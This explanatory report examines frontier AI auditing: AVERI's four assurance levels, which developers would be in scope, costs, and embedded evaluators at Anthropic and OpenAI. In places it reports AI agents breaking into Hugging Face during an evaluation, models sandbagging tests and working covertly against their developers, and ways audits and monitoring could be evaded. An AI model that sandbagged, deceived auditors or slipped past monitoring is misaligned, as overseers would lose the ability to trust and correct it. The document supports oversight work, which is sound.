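# Auditing every frontier AI developer: assurance levels, auditor numbers and the choice of audits

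## What is a frontier AI audit, and whom would universal coverage include?

A frontier AI audit is an independent check on a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Outside auditors use non-public information to verify the company's claims about the safety and security of those systems, and to evaluate the systems and the company's practices against standards. The standards may come from law, industry practice or the company's own policies. The closest familiar comparison is the financial audit, in which an accounting firm reads confidential books and reports how far outsiders can rely on the published accounts.

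Coverage would be universal if every frontier developer underwent an audit suited to its risk and auditors kept the findings current. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January (Fortune, 2026). The US non-profit aims to make third-party auditing of frontier AI "effective and universal". In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes it as a think tank that will run some pilot audits but leave most of the work to others. The Decoder reported that it had $7.5 million in funding, some of it from employees of AI companies.

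### Assessment, evaluation, verification, audit

Assessment is the broadest term, covering any effort to determine the properties of an AI system or the company behind it, whether careful or casual and whether based on public or private evidence. Evaluation means measuring or characterising something, such as how often a model writes working exploit code. Verification means determining whether a specific statement is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power used in a training run. An audit is a systematic assessment in which a qualified party examines an organisation's records, technology and claims, then gives outsiders a conclusion they can rely on to a stated degree. Four proposed assurance levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, grade that degree.

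In 2025, Anthropic asked METR, a US non-profit that tests AI models, to review a pilot report on the risk that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models would commit sabotage. This was an early example of a frontier AI audit, though a light one, in which the auditor still takes a good deal on trust. METR examined Anthropic's method, test results, deployment information and descriptions of safeguards. It also saw unredacted material, so it could tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable. A benchmark run, which scores a model's answers to a fixed set of tasks, would have produced only a score. A red-teaming exercise, in which testers attack a system in any way they can think of, would have produced only a list of successful attacks. Audits often include both, but the auditor has to connect the results to a claim and take responsibility for the conclusion.

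How much an auditor can establish depends on their access to the model. With black-box access, the auditor sends inputs to the model and sees only its outputs. Gray-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals, such as its intermediate reasoning, the probabilities it assigns to words, or samples of internal logs. White-box access covers everything, including the training data, the architecture and the weights, the numbers produced by training that in effect make up the model.

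### Why the company is the unit

Over the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI models that act through software tools with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share models. OpenAI was running the agents in a cyber evaluation, according to the investigation that METR published in August. An auditor who had examined only public products such as ChatGPT could have truthfully reported that their filters worked and still missed these agents. California's attorney general has since sued OpenAI and alleges that the breach was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That number is a plaintiff's claim, but even a fraction of it would be reason to audit internal systems as well as public products.

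Developers run many systems at once, including early checkpoints, preview builds for partners, versions with looser guardrails for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than any product on sale. Even a single model can behave differently after an engineer changes its instructions or relaxes a filter, so a sound finding can be out of date within days. Components that are safe on their own can also be unsafe in combination. For example, a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may carry them out in small steps when it runs as an agent. Securing the customer interface also doesn't protect weights stored on a poorly defended server, and a thief who copies them can run the model without the filters.

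For these reasons, AVERI wants auditors to examine organisations, a case that Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss in *Scaling Laws*. Auditors would look at the models and the software around them, the computing hardware (where an unannounced training run would leave traces), and governance, meaning who approves a release, on what evidence, and whether staff can object. However, a verdict on a company is much harder to reach than a verdict on a model, and the lightest audits do not attempt to judge the company.

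OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 provide part of what a frontier AI audit would cover. Apollo Research will study whether selected models, some of them unreleased, could covertly work against their developers; METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run; Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations; and Goodfire will analyse models during training. Depending on the task, the assessors get checkpoints, source code, training data and conversations with the engineers. This access is far deeper than the black-box access most outside evaluators had a year earlier. However, each assessor has a separate remit, and ITPro mentions no lead auditor responsible for a conclusion about OpenAI as a whole.

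### Counting the developers

AVERI and its collaborators define frontier AI as general-purpose systems that are at most a year behind the best in existence across a wide range of capability tests. A frontier developer trains such a system or substantially extends one, for example through further training. A company that only builds someone else's model into its product is not a frontier developer.

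Turning this into a list requires a common scale. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes a Capabilities Index that combines many benchmarks into one score, with GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a 14-point gap is a lag of roughly a year. The table gives each developer's best score among models released up to June 2026 and the lag implied by that rate.

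| Developer | Country | Best model | Score | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | 0 |
| Anthropic | United States | Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | under 1 |
| Google DeepMind | United States | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | 5 |
| Meta | United States | Muse Spark | 154.6 | 6 |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.2 | 7 |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.2 | 152.7 | 7 |
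| Moonshot | China | Kimi K2.6 | 151.4 | 8 |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 149.7 | 10 |
| xAI | United States | Grok 4.3 Beta | 148.9 | 11 |

All nine developers qualify, and two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and Xiaomi, probably do too. A rival index from the firm Artificial Analysis, which MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026) reproduced in June, placed their models above those of xAI and DeepSeek. Including them makes eleven developers, five American and six Chinese. There could be more, because an index covers only the models that someone has tested.

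Eleven is still a fair working figure for late 2026, though only four of those developers are certain. By early December the bar had risen to 153.4, the score of Gemini 3 Pro, which had been the best model a year earlier. Only OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had already passed that score by June, and Alibaba was a quarter of a point short. But a developer that kept the same distance from the frontier would have gained six or seven points in the second half of the year, enough to put all nine over the bar.

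Other rules give quite different lists.

| Rule | Developers in scope | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Within a year of the best model | All eleven | 11 |
| Within three months, on June's scores | OpenAI, Anthropic | 2 |
| Within three months at some release since December 2025 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta | 4 |
| Training compute above 10²⁵ operations | OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Alibaba; presumably Google and Meta | 4 to 6 |
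| Training compute above 10²⁶ operations | xAI, on published estimates | 1 |
| Annual revenue above $500 million | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Alibaba, Xiaomi | about 7 |

The index is too imprecise to support a three-month rule. Three months correspond to 3.5 points, but Epoch AI's uncertainty interval for Gemini 3.1 Pro runs from 152.5 to 163.0, a width of 10.5 points. Meta is only narrowly on the four-company list, because Muse Spark trailed the best model at the time by 3.3 points.

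Legislators like compute thresholds because a company can predict whether it will cross one. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ training operations and California's SB 53 at 10²⁶. But these thresholds are a poor guide to capability. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V4-Pro used 3 percent less compute than the EU threshold, yet it scores level with GPT-5, which used about seven times as much compute as DeepSeek's model. xAI, the lowest scorer of the nine developers, is the only one with an estimate above California's threshold. Epoch AI marks its figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 as speculative and has none for most 2026 models, so surely more than one developer has crossed 10²⁶. Companies also get a growing share of their results from the compute a model uses while it answers, which a training threshold doesn't count.

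A revenue threshold counts income from a company's whole business. At $500 million, the figure in SB 53, it would include Google, Meta, Alibaba and Xiaomi because of their revenue from advertising, retail and phones, regardless of what their AI earns. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax are the most likely to fall below the threshold, and three of those four publish the weights of models in the table above.

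### Open weights and internal systems

An open-weight developer lets anyone download its model, so outsiders can already inspect the finished product more closely than most auditors can inspect a closed one. An audit can also cover what outsiders cannot examine, including the training data, the record of tests before release, the reasoning behind the decision to publish, and the security around the next model. It cannot establish much about safeguards in use, because other people run the model on their own machines and can remove the safeguards. The developer also cannot recall a model after a bad finding, so an audit has to come before release to do much good.

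Companies that use their AI only internally are also frontier developers, because the definition depends on building a system, not selling it. However, they are hard to find. Epoch AI's table lists one unreleased system, Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, without a score, and a company that released none of its models might not appear at all. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may score low on the index despite being very capable in its own domain, so the definition could exclude a dangerous biology model that deserves an audit.

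### Should coverage be universal?

The first argument for auditing all eleven developers is that someone who wants to misuse AI can choose the model with the weakest safeguards, as long as it is capable enough. Other developers can match a leading model's capabilities quickly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro came out with open weights in April 2026, a little over eight months after GPT-5, and had almost exactly the same general score. Similar general scores don't prove equal skill in a specific field such as virology, but they suggest that the capabilities that worried people about GPT-5 were available without OpenAI's filters within a year.

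An audited company pays for the audit, takes engineers away from other work and may have to delay a release, while an unaudited rival can make the same safety claims without doing any of this. If customers cannot tell the two apart, the audited company is at a disadvantage. The Decoder notes that business customers and insurers could change this by requiring audits, and Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* credits three US states with laying the legal groundwork.

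Auditors who see several companies can also compare them, notice recurring failures, and recommend one company's good safeguards to the others. This benefit supports *universal* coverage less strongly than proponents suggest, because auditors can make comparisons without seeing every company. They also presumably learn less from the tenth audit of similar companies than from the third.

A sceptic could accept all this and still argue for auditing only the leading companies. New dangers appear first in the most capable systems, which nobody has yet studied, and in June only two companies were within three months of the frontier. By the time a follower catches up, evaluators know what to look for. Auditors are scarce, so auditing a company eleven months behind takes time away from auditing OpenAI or Anthropic. Compulsory audits may also protect large companies from small ones. Broadband Breakfast's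 *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) cites a September paper from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, that warns of capture and "regulatory moats".

The sceptic is right about new dangers, but the argument is much less convincing for known ones, because a follower that acquires a capability does not necessarily acquire the safeguard. The leaders also change. Google had the top model in November 2025 but was five months behind by June, and Epoch AI finds that no model since GPT-4 has led for much more than three months. Auditors who wait for a company to reach the front will start from nothing when an audit is most needed. The objection therefore supports spending most of the effort on the leaders, but not leaving the others unaudited. The worry about moats is strongest at the edge of the definition, where a start-up that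 further trains somebody else's open model could count as a frontier developer.

Six of the eleven developers are Chinese, which is a harder obstacle to overcome. China requires a security assessment before "important data" leaves the country, and US export controls restrict access in the other direction. At the end of 2025, no outside test of a Chinese frontier system before its release was publicly known. Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk framework of July 2025 does mention third-party auditing, but universal coverage would need auditors who can work under Chinese law and whose conclusions governments and customers elsewhere would accept.

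## What does each level of assurance establish, and what does it cost?

An AI Assurance Level (AAL) describes how much of an audit's conclusion rests on evidence the auditor checked and how much rests on assumptions. The level describes the audit rather than the company, so an audit at a high level such as AAL-3 could conclude with great confidence that a developer's safeguards are poor. AVERI and its collaborators proposed the four levels in January 2026 as preliminary sketches.

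| | AAL-1: limited | AAL-2: moderate | AAL-3: high | AAL-4: very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Several months at least | Several years for the lead auditor | Continuous |
| Access to systems | Several model versions through an API, with safety filters on or off | Gray-box access to key systems; samples of training and test logs; computing records | White-box access to every model; training data; detailed logs and computing accounts | Tamper-evident logs across the infrastructure; weights, data and live configurations |
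| Access to the organisation | Signed statements, an organisation chart, key staff | Safety cases, release decisions, past incidents, staff in several departments | Any process or decision; all relevant staff; internal messages about safety and security | Full access for several separate teams; short-notice site inspections |
| Methods | Private tests for dangerous capabilities; limited red-teaming; document review | Repeating a sample of the company's tests; extensive red-teaming; matching the audited model to the deployed one | Automated monitoring; study of model internals; review of major decisions as they happen | Chips that certify their own state; destructive tests of sample hardware; attacks on the verification tools |
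| Who audits | One organisation or a small team | Accredited auditors under a lead auditor, with specialists where needed | Several accredited auditors, not paid by the developer, under an oversight body | Accredited lead auditors and specialists, probably with governments |
| Can detect | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in documents | Negligence; cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs |
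| Cannot detect | Capabilities that only skilled testers can draw out; any intentional concealment | Problems outside the sample; hidden systems; sophisticated fraud | Compromised monitoring tools; collusion; tampered hardware | Wholly new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in trusted cryptography |
| Example conclusion | Three weeks of API testing produced no evidence of reliable help with novel cyberattacks | Auditors reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Auditors see every major training run, and computing accounts show no undisclosed run above an agreed size | Hardware records confirm that the company kept to agreed limits on dangerous further training, even allowing for evasion |
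| Estimated cost | $300,000–$600,000 | About $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
| Forecast in January 2026 | Already achievable | Early to mid-2026 | Possibly early 2027 | Possibly late 2027 |

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to develop or use. The boundaries between the levels are rough. For example, AVERI and its collaborators describe AAL-1 access as black-box, but they also let the auditor see a model's intermediate reasoning and word probabilities, which normally counts as gray-box access.

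### What each step removes from trust

Suppose a developer claims that it never releases a model that hasn't passed its tests for help with biological weapons. At AAL-1, the auditor runs their own tests on one model, reads the release policy, and gets a signed statement that staff followed it. The auditor's tests are useful, especially with the safety filters off, because a model that refuses to help may still be able to help once somebody gets around the refusal. But the claim covers every release, and for the other releases the auditor has only the signed statement. Fortune likened this level to the external evaluations that AI companies were already using in January.

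At AAL-2, auditors no longer have to rely on company statements for most of what they conclude. They still read the company's documents, but mainly to find out where to look. They obtain the release checklists and decision records for some of the models, rerun some of the tests, and ask staff how decisions really get made. They also look for sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. To confirm they examined the right model, they can build a statistical signature from its responses and compare it with one from the service customers use.

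They still have to trust the sample. If a developer has released 20 models and skipped the tests for two of them, auditors who pick five models at random will miss both about 55 percent of the time. This assumes that the auditors recognise every skipped test they see and that the company has no influence over the selection.

At AAL-3, auditors no longer need to assume that the sample represents the rest, because everything the company does is in scope by default. The difficulty is then confirming that the company's list of models is complete. One way is compute accounting, in which auditors compare the company's total computing power with the amount its declared jobs used. A hidden training run could have used no more than the unexplained remainder.

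A developer's accounts of its chip use have to be nearly complete, because even a small gap could hide the training of a frontier model. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 advanced chips for 90 days and can account for 97 percent of the chip-hours. The missing 3 percent is about 6.5 million chip-hours. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, that is enough for about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly as many as Epoch AI estimates were used for the whole training of DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

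This is why AAL-3 also calls for "proof of training", meaning cryptographic evidence that a given model came from a given training run. In one design, the developer records tamper-evident fingerprints of its data, code and intermediate checkpoints during training. The auditor later repeats a few randomly chosen stretches of the run and checks that the results match.

AAL-3 auditors would catch most concealment, but they assume that their monitoring tools work and that at least one auditor is honest and competent. AAL-4 auditors drop the first assumption and plan for a company that has forged its logs or tampered with its chips. They would rely on hardware attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about its identity and settings, and would take some chips apart to check for tampering. Separate teams would repeat one another's work, and employees could claim a bounty for reporting computing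 power the company had not declared. AVERI and its collaborators call this "treaty-grade" assurance because the most likely customers are governments that distrust each other, such as the United States and China.

Each higher level of assurance also exposes more to theft. For example, a spy could reach model weights through an auditor who can inspect them. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method, might reduce this risk by letting a company prove a statement about its system without revealing the system itself. In January, however, they still needed too much computing power for practical use at scale.

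### How far to trust the cost estimates

AVERI and its collaborators give their estimates "with very high uncertainty". By these estimates, AVERI's $7.5 million in funding would buy 12 to 25 audits at AAL-1, or at most seven at AAL-2. The developer's staff also have to sit for interviews and find logs, which takes more time at higher levels.

The estimate for the upper levels is harder to believe. It puts both AAL-3 and AAL-4 at several million dollars a year, although AAL-4 adds several independent teams, site inspections and hardware tests. Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal in 2001, had been paying its auditor Arthur Andersen $25 million for audit work alone. The comparison is loose because Enron's business was far more complicated than an AI developer's. But its accountants could use methods established over more than a century, while auditors of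 frontier AI would have to invent many of theirs. Several million dollars may well be right for a pilot at AAL-3, but it looks much too low for AAL-4.

Automation could lower the price of audits, as could spreading the cost of tools over many of them. But as AI systems become more dangerous, auditors may want to spend those savings on more computing power for harder tests. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit.

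### How the forecasts have held up

AAL-2 was forecast for early to mid-2026 if the industry invested in common methods and ways to protect trade secrets. The clearest candidates for that level came in the autumn, first at Anthropic and then at OpenAI.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, the team's six members received company hardware, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, and Anthropic may ask for redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data. METR may tell the public what kind of material it had to remove and whether it agrees with the removal, according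 to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

This arrangement is best classed as AAL-2, with some of the access of AAL-3. METR can look for direct evidence across the company, whereas an AAL-1 auditor would have to accept signed statements. It also has a standing presence, and Anthropic encourages employees to talk to the team as they would to colleagues who work on alignment. But AAL-3 requires several accredited auditors, an oversight body that reads the unredacted reports, and accounts of computing use good enough to expose a hidden training run. Neither CNA nor UA.News reports any of these.

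The size of the team also rules out AAL-3, where auditors have to cover the whole company. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with the flow of documents, and he adds that press releases never mention the parts nobody reviews. Krell is right that permission to read everything is worth much less without the time to read it. But his objection does not rule out AAL-2, where auditors draw their conclusions from a sample. METR also appears free to choose much of that sample itself, which is better than reviewing whatever Anthropic hands over.

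OpenAI's agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire are harder to assign to an assurance level. In its study of covert behaviour by models, for example, Apollo will also judge whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect such behaviour, and it gets training data, examples of behaviour that OpenAI's systems flagged, and records of OpenAI's responses, according to ITPro. An auditor with that material can directly test the claim that the safeguards would work, as AAL-2 requires. The outline of OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also lists protocols for conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and disputes, and AAL-2 calls for similar measures to protect auditors' independence.

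Access to people is much narrower. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In the same article, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

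An auditor who needs permission to hear from a worried engineer will struggle to learn how a company makes its decisions. Apollo's assessment would therefore support no more than an AAL-1 conclusion about OpenAI as a company, though it could reach AAL-2 on its narrow question about covert behaviour. Goodfire's work is even less like an audit. It involves very deep access, but ITPro reports that its "primary audience" is OpenAI's own researchers, which makes Goodfire closer to a consultant that also publishes.

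UA.News reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that specialises in biological risks, carries out narrow reviews for Anthropic and needs the company's permission to publish the results. These reviews are at most AAL-1, the bottom of the scale. Even if SecureBio's testing is excellent, outsiders cannot know whether the published reviews are typical of all those it wrote.

The AAL-2 forecast was therefore somewhat optimistic. By 4 December METR's team had been working inside Anthropic for about seven weeks, and an AAL-2 audit takes months. No developer appears to have completed a company-wide AAL-2 audit.

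The forecast for AAL-3 was right about auditors' access but probably wrong about the technology. AVERI and its collaborators had suggested embedded auditors as a low-tech way to reach the upper levels, and Anthropic took a large step towards this before the end of the year. The technology is much less advanced. By January, the most relevant trial of confidential testing, by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the non-profit OpenMined, had covered only small systems that no customer used. A well-staffed team could perhaps carry out something close to AAL-3 at one willing company during 2027, if it made up for missing technology with unusually close personal access. A full AAL-3 audit in early 2027 looks unlikely. AAL-4 by late 2027 looks even less likely, because it needs tools that depend on the unfinished work for AAL-3, and probably also agreement between governments.

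### Older scales in accounting and computer security

Accountants have long offered two levels of assurance. To give *limited* assurance, an accountant mostly questions managers and looks for figures that don't make sense, then reports that nothing came to their attention to suggest a serious error. To give *reasonable* assurance, the accountant tests transactions and internal controls, seeks confirmation from banks and customers, and gives a positive opinion that the accounts are fair. The example conclusions for the first two AALs follow this pattern. The AAL-1 auditor found no evidence of a problem, while the AAL-2 auditor confirmed that the company followed its procedure.

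AVERI and its collaborators equate AAL-2 with reasonable assurance, which is a little generous. Financial auditors must seek reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no material misstatement, whether from error or fraud, although they often fail to catch fraud, as they did at Enron. An AAL-2 auditor may assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. In this respect an AAL-2 audit provides less assurance than the audit of an ordinary listed company, and the comparison could easily mislead a reader who knows accounting.

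The nearest equivalent in computer security is the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating products such as operating systems and smart cards, which has seven Evaluation Assurance Levels (EALs). The vendor first writes a security target, a document stating which threats the product should resist and under what conditions. At EAL1, a laboratory checks that the product's security functions work as described. At EAL4, it also reviews the design and part of the source code, and at EAL7 the vendor must supply mathematical proofs about the design. A higher EAL gives more confidence that the product meets its security target, but it doesn't mean that the target is more demanding.

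In 2002 Microsoft had Windows 2000 certified at EAL4, a respectable level for a commercial operating system. But the requirements used in the evaluation were written for well-managed users with no hostile intent, and covered protection only against accidental or casual attempts to break in. Less than a year later, the Blaster worm spread across the internet through a flaw in Windows 2000 and its successor, Windows XP. The certificate was accurate, but customers who took EAL4 to mean "safe to connect to the internet" had misread it.

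The same thing could happen with AALs if developers chose modest claims for auditors to verify. AVERI and its collaborators recognize this risk and want auditors to measure companies against outside standards as well as the companies' own claims. That helps only to the extent that demanding standards exist, and there were few in January.

Higher Common Criteria levels mainly guard against hidden weaknesses in the product and more capable outside attackers, whereas the higher AALs treat the audited company itself as a possible attacker. This is why the higher AALs resemble arms control more than product testing. A Common Criteria certificate also covers one version of a product in one configuration. At AAL-3, a certificate is supposed to lapse or drop to a lower level when the company makes a material change.

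### One number for many scopes

An audit can examine one area thoroughly and another only superficially. AVERI and its collaborators want auditors to cover four kinds of risk: misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. Auditors might study a developer's models at AAL-3 without asking who can copy the weights. If the developer then advertised an "AAL-3 audit", it would badly mislead people about the company as a whole, even though the description was true of its models.

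Auditors could avoid this by giving the company the level of its weakest part. That rule is safe, but it discards information and gives a developer little reason to improve anything except its worst area. Apollo's close work on covert behaviour would not affect the overall grade. It would be better to grade each claim separately, and to give the whole company a level only when one lead auditor has enough evidence to defend it. AVERI and its collaborators already ask auditors to state the scope of each report and explain any exclusions, but people repeat a level more often than the scope statement that goes with it.

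The Common Criteria countries had a similar problem. Since 2014 they have generally recognised one another's certificates only up to EAL2, unless the evaluation follows detailed requirements they have agreed for that type of product. In practice, they now rely less on the level and more on a shared list of what the laboratory must check. Frontier AI auditors will probably need such lists too, for example a standard set of checks to support any claim about the security of model weights.

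Levels are still useful, because the words companies use in their place are even vaguer. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that six companies signed a White House accord in September, pledging to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". That phrase doesn't specify how deep the audit must go, so on its face a few weeks of testing at AAL-1 would be enough. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, separately promised "employee-like access". Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) argues that OpenAI's programme plausibly meets the accord but falls short of Altman's promise. There would be much less room for dispute if Altman had named a level and a scope.

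### A high level is not a verdict of safety

Accountants use the term "expectations gap" for the difference between what the public thinks an audit guarantees and what the auditor promises. The gap is likely to be wider for AI. AVERI and its collaborators expect auditors to let companies fix problems before the results come out, so most published conclusions will probably be favourable. After a few years, people may reasonably start to read "AAL-3" as meaning that a company passed.

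Better access helps auditors establish that a company ran the tests it described, on the model it uses, and reported the results honestly. Whether those tests predict how the model will behave in the world is a scientific question that no amount of access can settle. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, told NPR that it is "very difficult" to ensure that evaluators learn much from the results about settings they didn't test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that broadening an evaluation from a model to a system, and then to several interacting agents, adds sources of variance to the result.

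Reuel's point is a problem for the scheme because auditors at the higher levels are supposed to examine these broader systems. They may become more certain that the company is honest but remain quite unsure how its agents will behave. AVERI and its collaborators partly concede this, saying that even AAL-3 leaves room for unknown weaknesses in the best current alignment techniques.

Accountants reduce the confusion by keeping the verdict separate from the level of assurance. An auditor giving reasonable assurance can issue a clean opinion, a qualified one, an adverse one, or a disclaimer, which means the auditor could not get enough evidence to form an opinion. The AAL scheme grades confidence but has no matching set of verdicts. Adding one would be easy, and the disclaimer would be especially useful for frontier AI, because even an auditor with full access will sometimes have to report that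 nobody yet knows how to test the claim.

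## Which developers should be audited at which level, and how often?

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026), the AVERI-led paper that introduced the four levels, recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. One possible definition of those companies, given in a footnote, is any that have produced, within the past year, a system within three months of the state of the art at the time. By that definition, on scores up to June 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta would need AAL-2 audits and the other seven developers AAL-1.

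The year-long look-back stops a company from dropping a level as soon as a rival overtakes it. Google had slipped behind by June, but it presumably still had the staff and chips to build another leading model. Companies near the three-month line have less protection. Meta only just qualified, and it would have needed only AAL-1, with no change in Meta itself, if a rival had released a slightly better model a week earlier.

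A more serious fault of drawing the line relative to the leader is that a developer's audit level can fall while its model stays just as dangerous. A model that can guide a novice through part of the work of making a pathogen remains as useful to a terrorist as other developers advance, but its developer may drop to AAL-1 and eventually stop counting as a frontier developer. Newer dangers are a good reason to examine the leaders more deeply, but they don't justify moving a follower down. The scheme needs at least one absolute trigger, such as a test result showing serious help with biological weapons, that keeps a developer at AAL-2 however far behind it falls.

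The minimum level is also vague for open-weight developers. Brundage and colleagues designed their scheme for closed models and consider only part of it relevant to open ones. At least three of the seven companies at AAL-1 publish their weights, so somebody still has to decide what an AAL-1 audit of an open-weight developer should contain.

### Capability, compute, revenue, deployment and incidents

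Capability is only one way to sort developers. A state working group's *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* of June 2025 favoured combining a model's capabilities with its level of risk and downstream impact, such as the number of commercial users, according to Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*. Later that year, California's legislators passed SB 53, which uses thresholds for compute and revenue instead. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and twelve colleagues, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, counts the choice of companies among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risk for years.

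| Criterion | What it tracks | How a developer could game it | How it goes out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | What the model can do | Keep the best model internal; submit a version that underperforms on tests | Tests become too easy; a leap by the leader lowers everyone else's tier |
| Training compute | The scale of a project, before it starts | Stop just below the line; train a small model on a larger one's outputs | Better methods produce the same capability with less compute |
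| Revenue | Ability to pay and, roughly, commercial reach | Give the model away; delay selling it | Last year's income says little about a fast-growing company |
| Deployment setting | Who is harmed when the system fails | Call a use experimental; sell through an intermediary | Customers connect the model to new tools and data |
| Incident history | Weaknesses that have already caused trouble | Monitor less; interpret reporting duties narrowly | The staff and systems behind an old incident have changed |

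A developer can predict its compute, so auditors can be in place before the model exists, whereas capability scores and incidents come too late for that.

Revenue is the weakest guide to how deep an audit should go. SB 53 counts the income of a developer's affiliates, so a large company can't stay below the revenue threshold by putting its models in a small subsidiary. But the threshold applies to revenue from the preceding calendar year, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). A company whose sales take off in January could therefore stay below it until the next year, and a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing would never reach it. The threshold is also partly a political compromise. Legislators raised it in 2025 to answer opponents of the bill, according to the California Assembly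 Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

Thresholds written into a statute are slow to correct. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have let California's attorney general update the definition of a large developer through rulemaking, as the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted. Under the Act as passed, officials can only recommend that the legislature change it. Rulemaking would be quicker, but companies could lobby the attorney general each time the definition came up for review.

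The deployment setting matters most for systems with no customers. Audit tiers are better based on what a system could reach if it misbehaved (the open internet, the company's own code, or the computers that train its successor) than on its number of users. Tiers based on user numbers would have left out the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. Auditors would have to check a system's access regularly, because an engineer can widen an agent's permissions in an afternoon.

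An incident should trigger a review, and the reviewer's findings should decide whether the company moves up a level. Basing the decision on the number of incidents would penalize companies that monitor their agents closely, because they will find more incidents than companies that hardly look. The number also depends on what counts as an incident. Under SB 53, a loss of control is reportable as such only if it results in death or injury, although deception by a model to get around its developer's controls can count separately.

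A workable scheme would set each developer's starting level by capability and raise it for dangerous deployment settings or bad findings after an incident. Compute would give early warning that a developer will soon need an audit. Revenue could help decide how much the developer pays, but not how closely it is examined. A developer would move down only after an auditor agreed that the reason for the higher level no longer applied. Otherwise it could lower its level by holding back a release or renaming a product.

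### When is a higher level worth its cost?

In principle, an audit should move up a level when the extra assurance is worth more than it costs. Let *p*₁ be the probability that a serious failing exists and an audit at the lower level misses it, and *p*₂ the same probability at the higher level. If the failing would cause a loss *L*, and the two audits cost *C*₁ and *C*₂, the upgrade pays when

(*p*₁ − *p*₂) × *L* > *C*₂ − *C*₁.

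If an AAL-1 audit costs $450,000, the middle of its estimated range, and an AAL-2 audit costs $1 million, upgrading costs an extra $550,000. Suppose that one developer in five has a serious failing, which AAL-1 auditors would miss 80 percent of the time and AAL-2 auditors 30 percent of the time. Upgrading then lowers the probability of a missed failing by 0.1, from 0.16 to 0.06, so it is worth the extra cost if a missed failing would cause a loss of more than $5.5 million.

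Upgrading from AAL-2 to AAL-3 is harder to justify. If AAL-3 cost $4 million a year and halved the remaining probability from 0.06 to 0.03, the upgrade would be worth its cost only if the loss exceeded $100 million. This is the basic argument for having tiers instead of auditing every developer at the highest level.

These detection rates are invented, because no one has measured how often auditors at each level miss a failing. The calculation also assumes that the company fixes whatever the auditors find. If it fixed only half of the additional failings, the break-even loss for AAL-2 would double to $11 million. The costs should include the company's staff time, any delay to a release, and the risk that deeper access leads to a leak. But a company that expects a close inspection may fix its weaknesses before the auditors arrive, which would lower *p*₂ without showing up in a count of findings.

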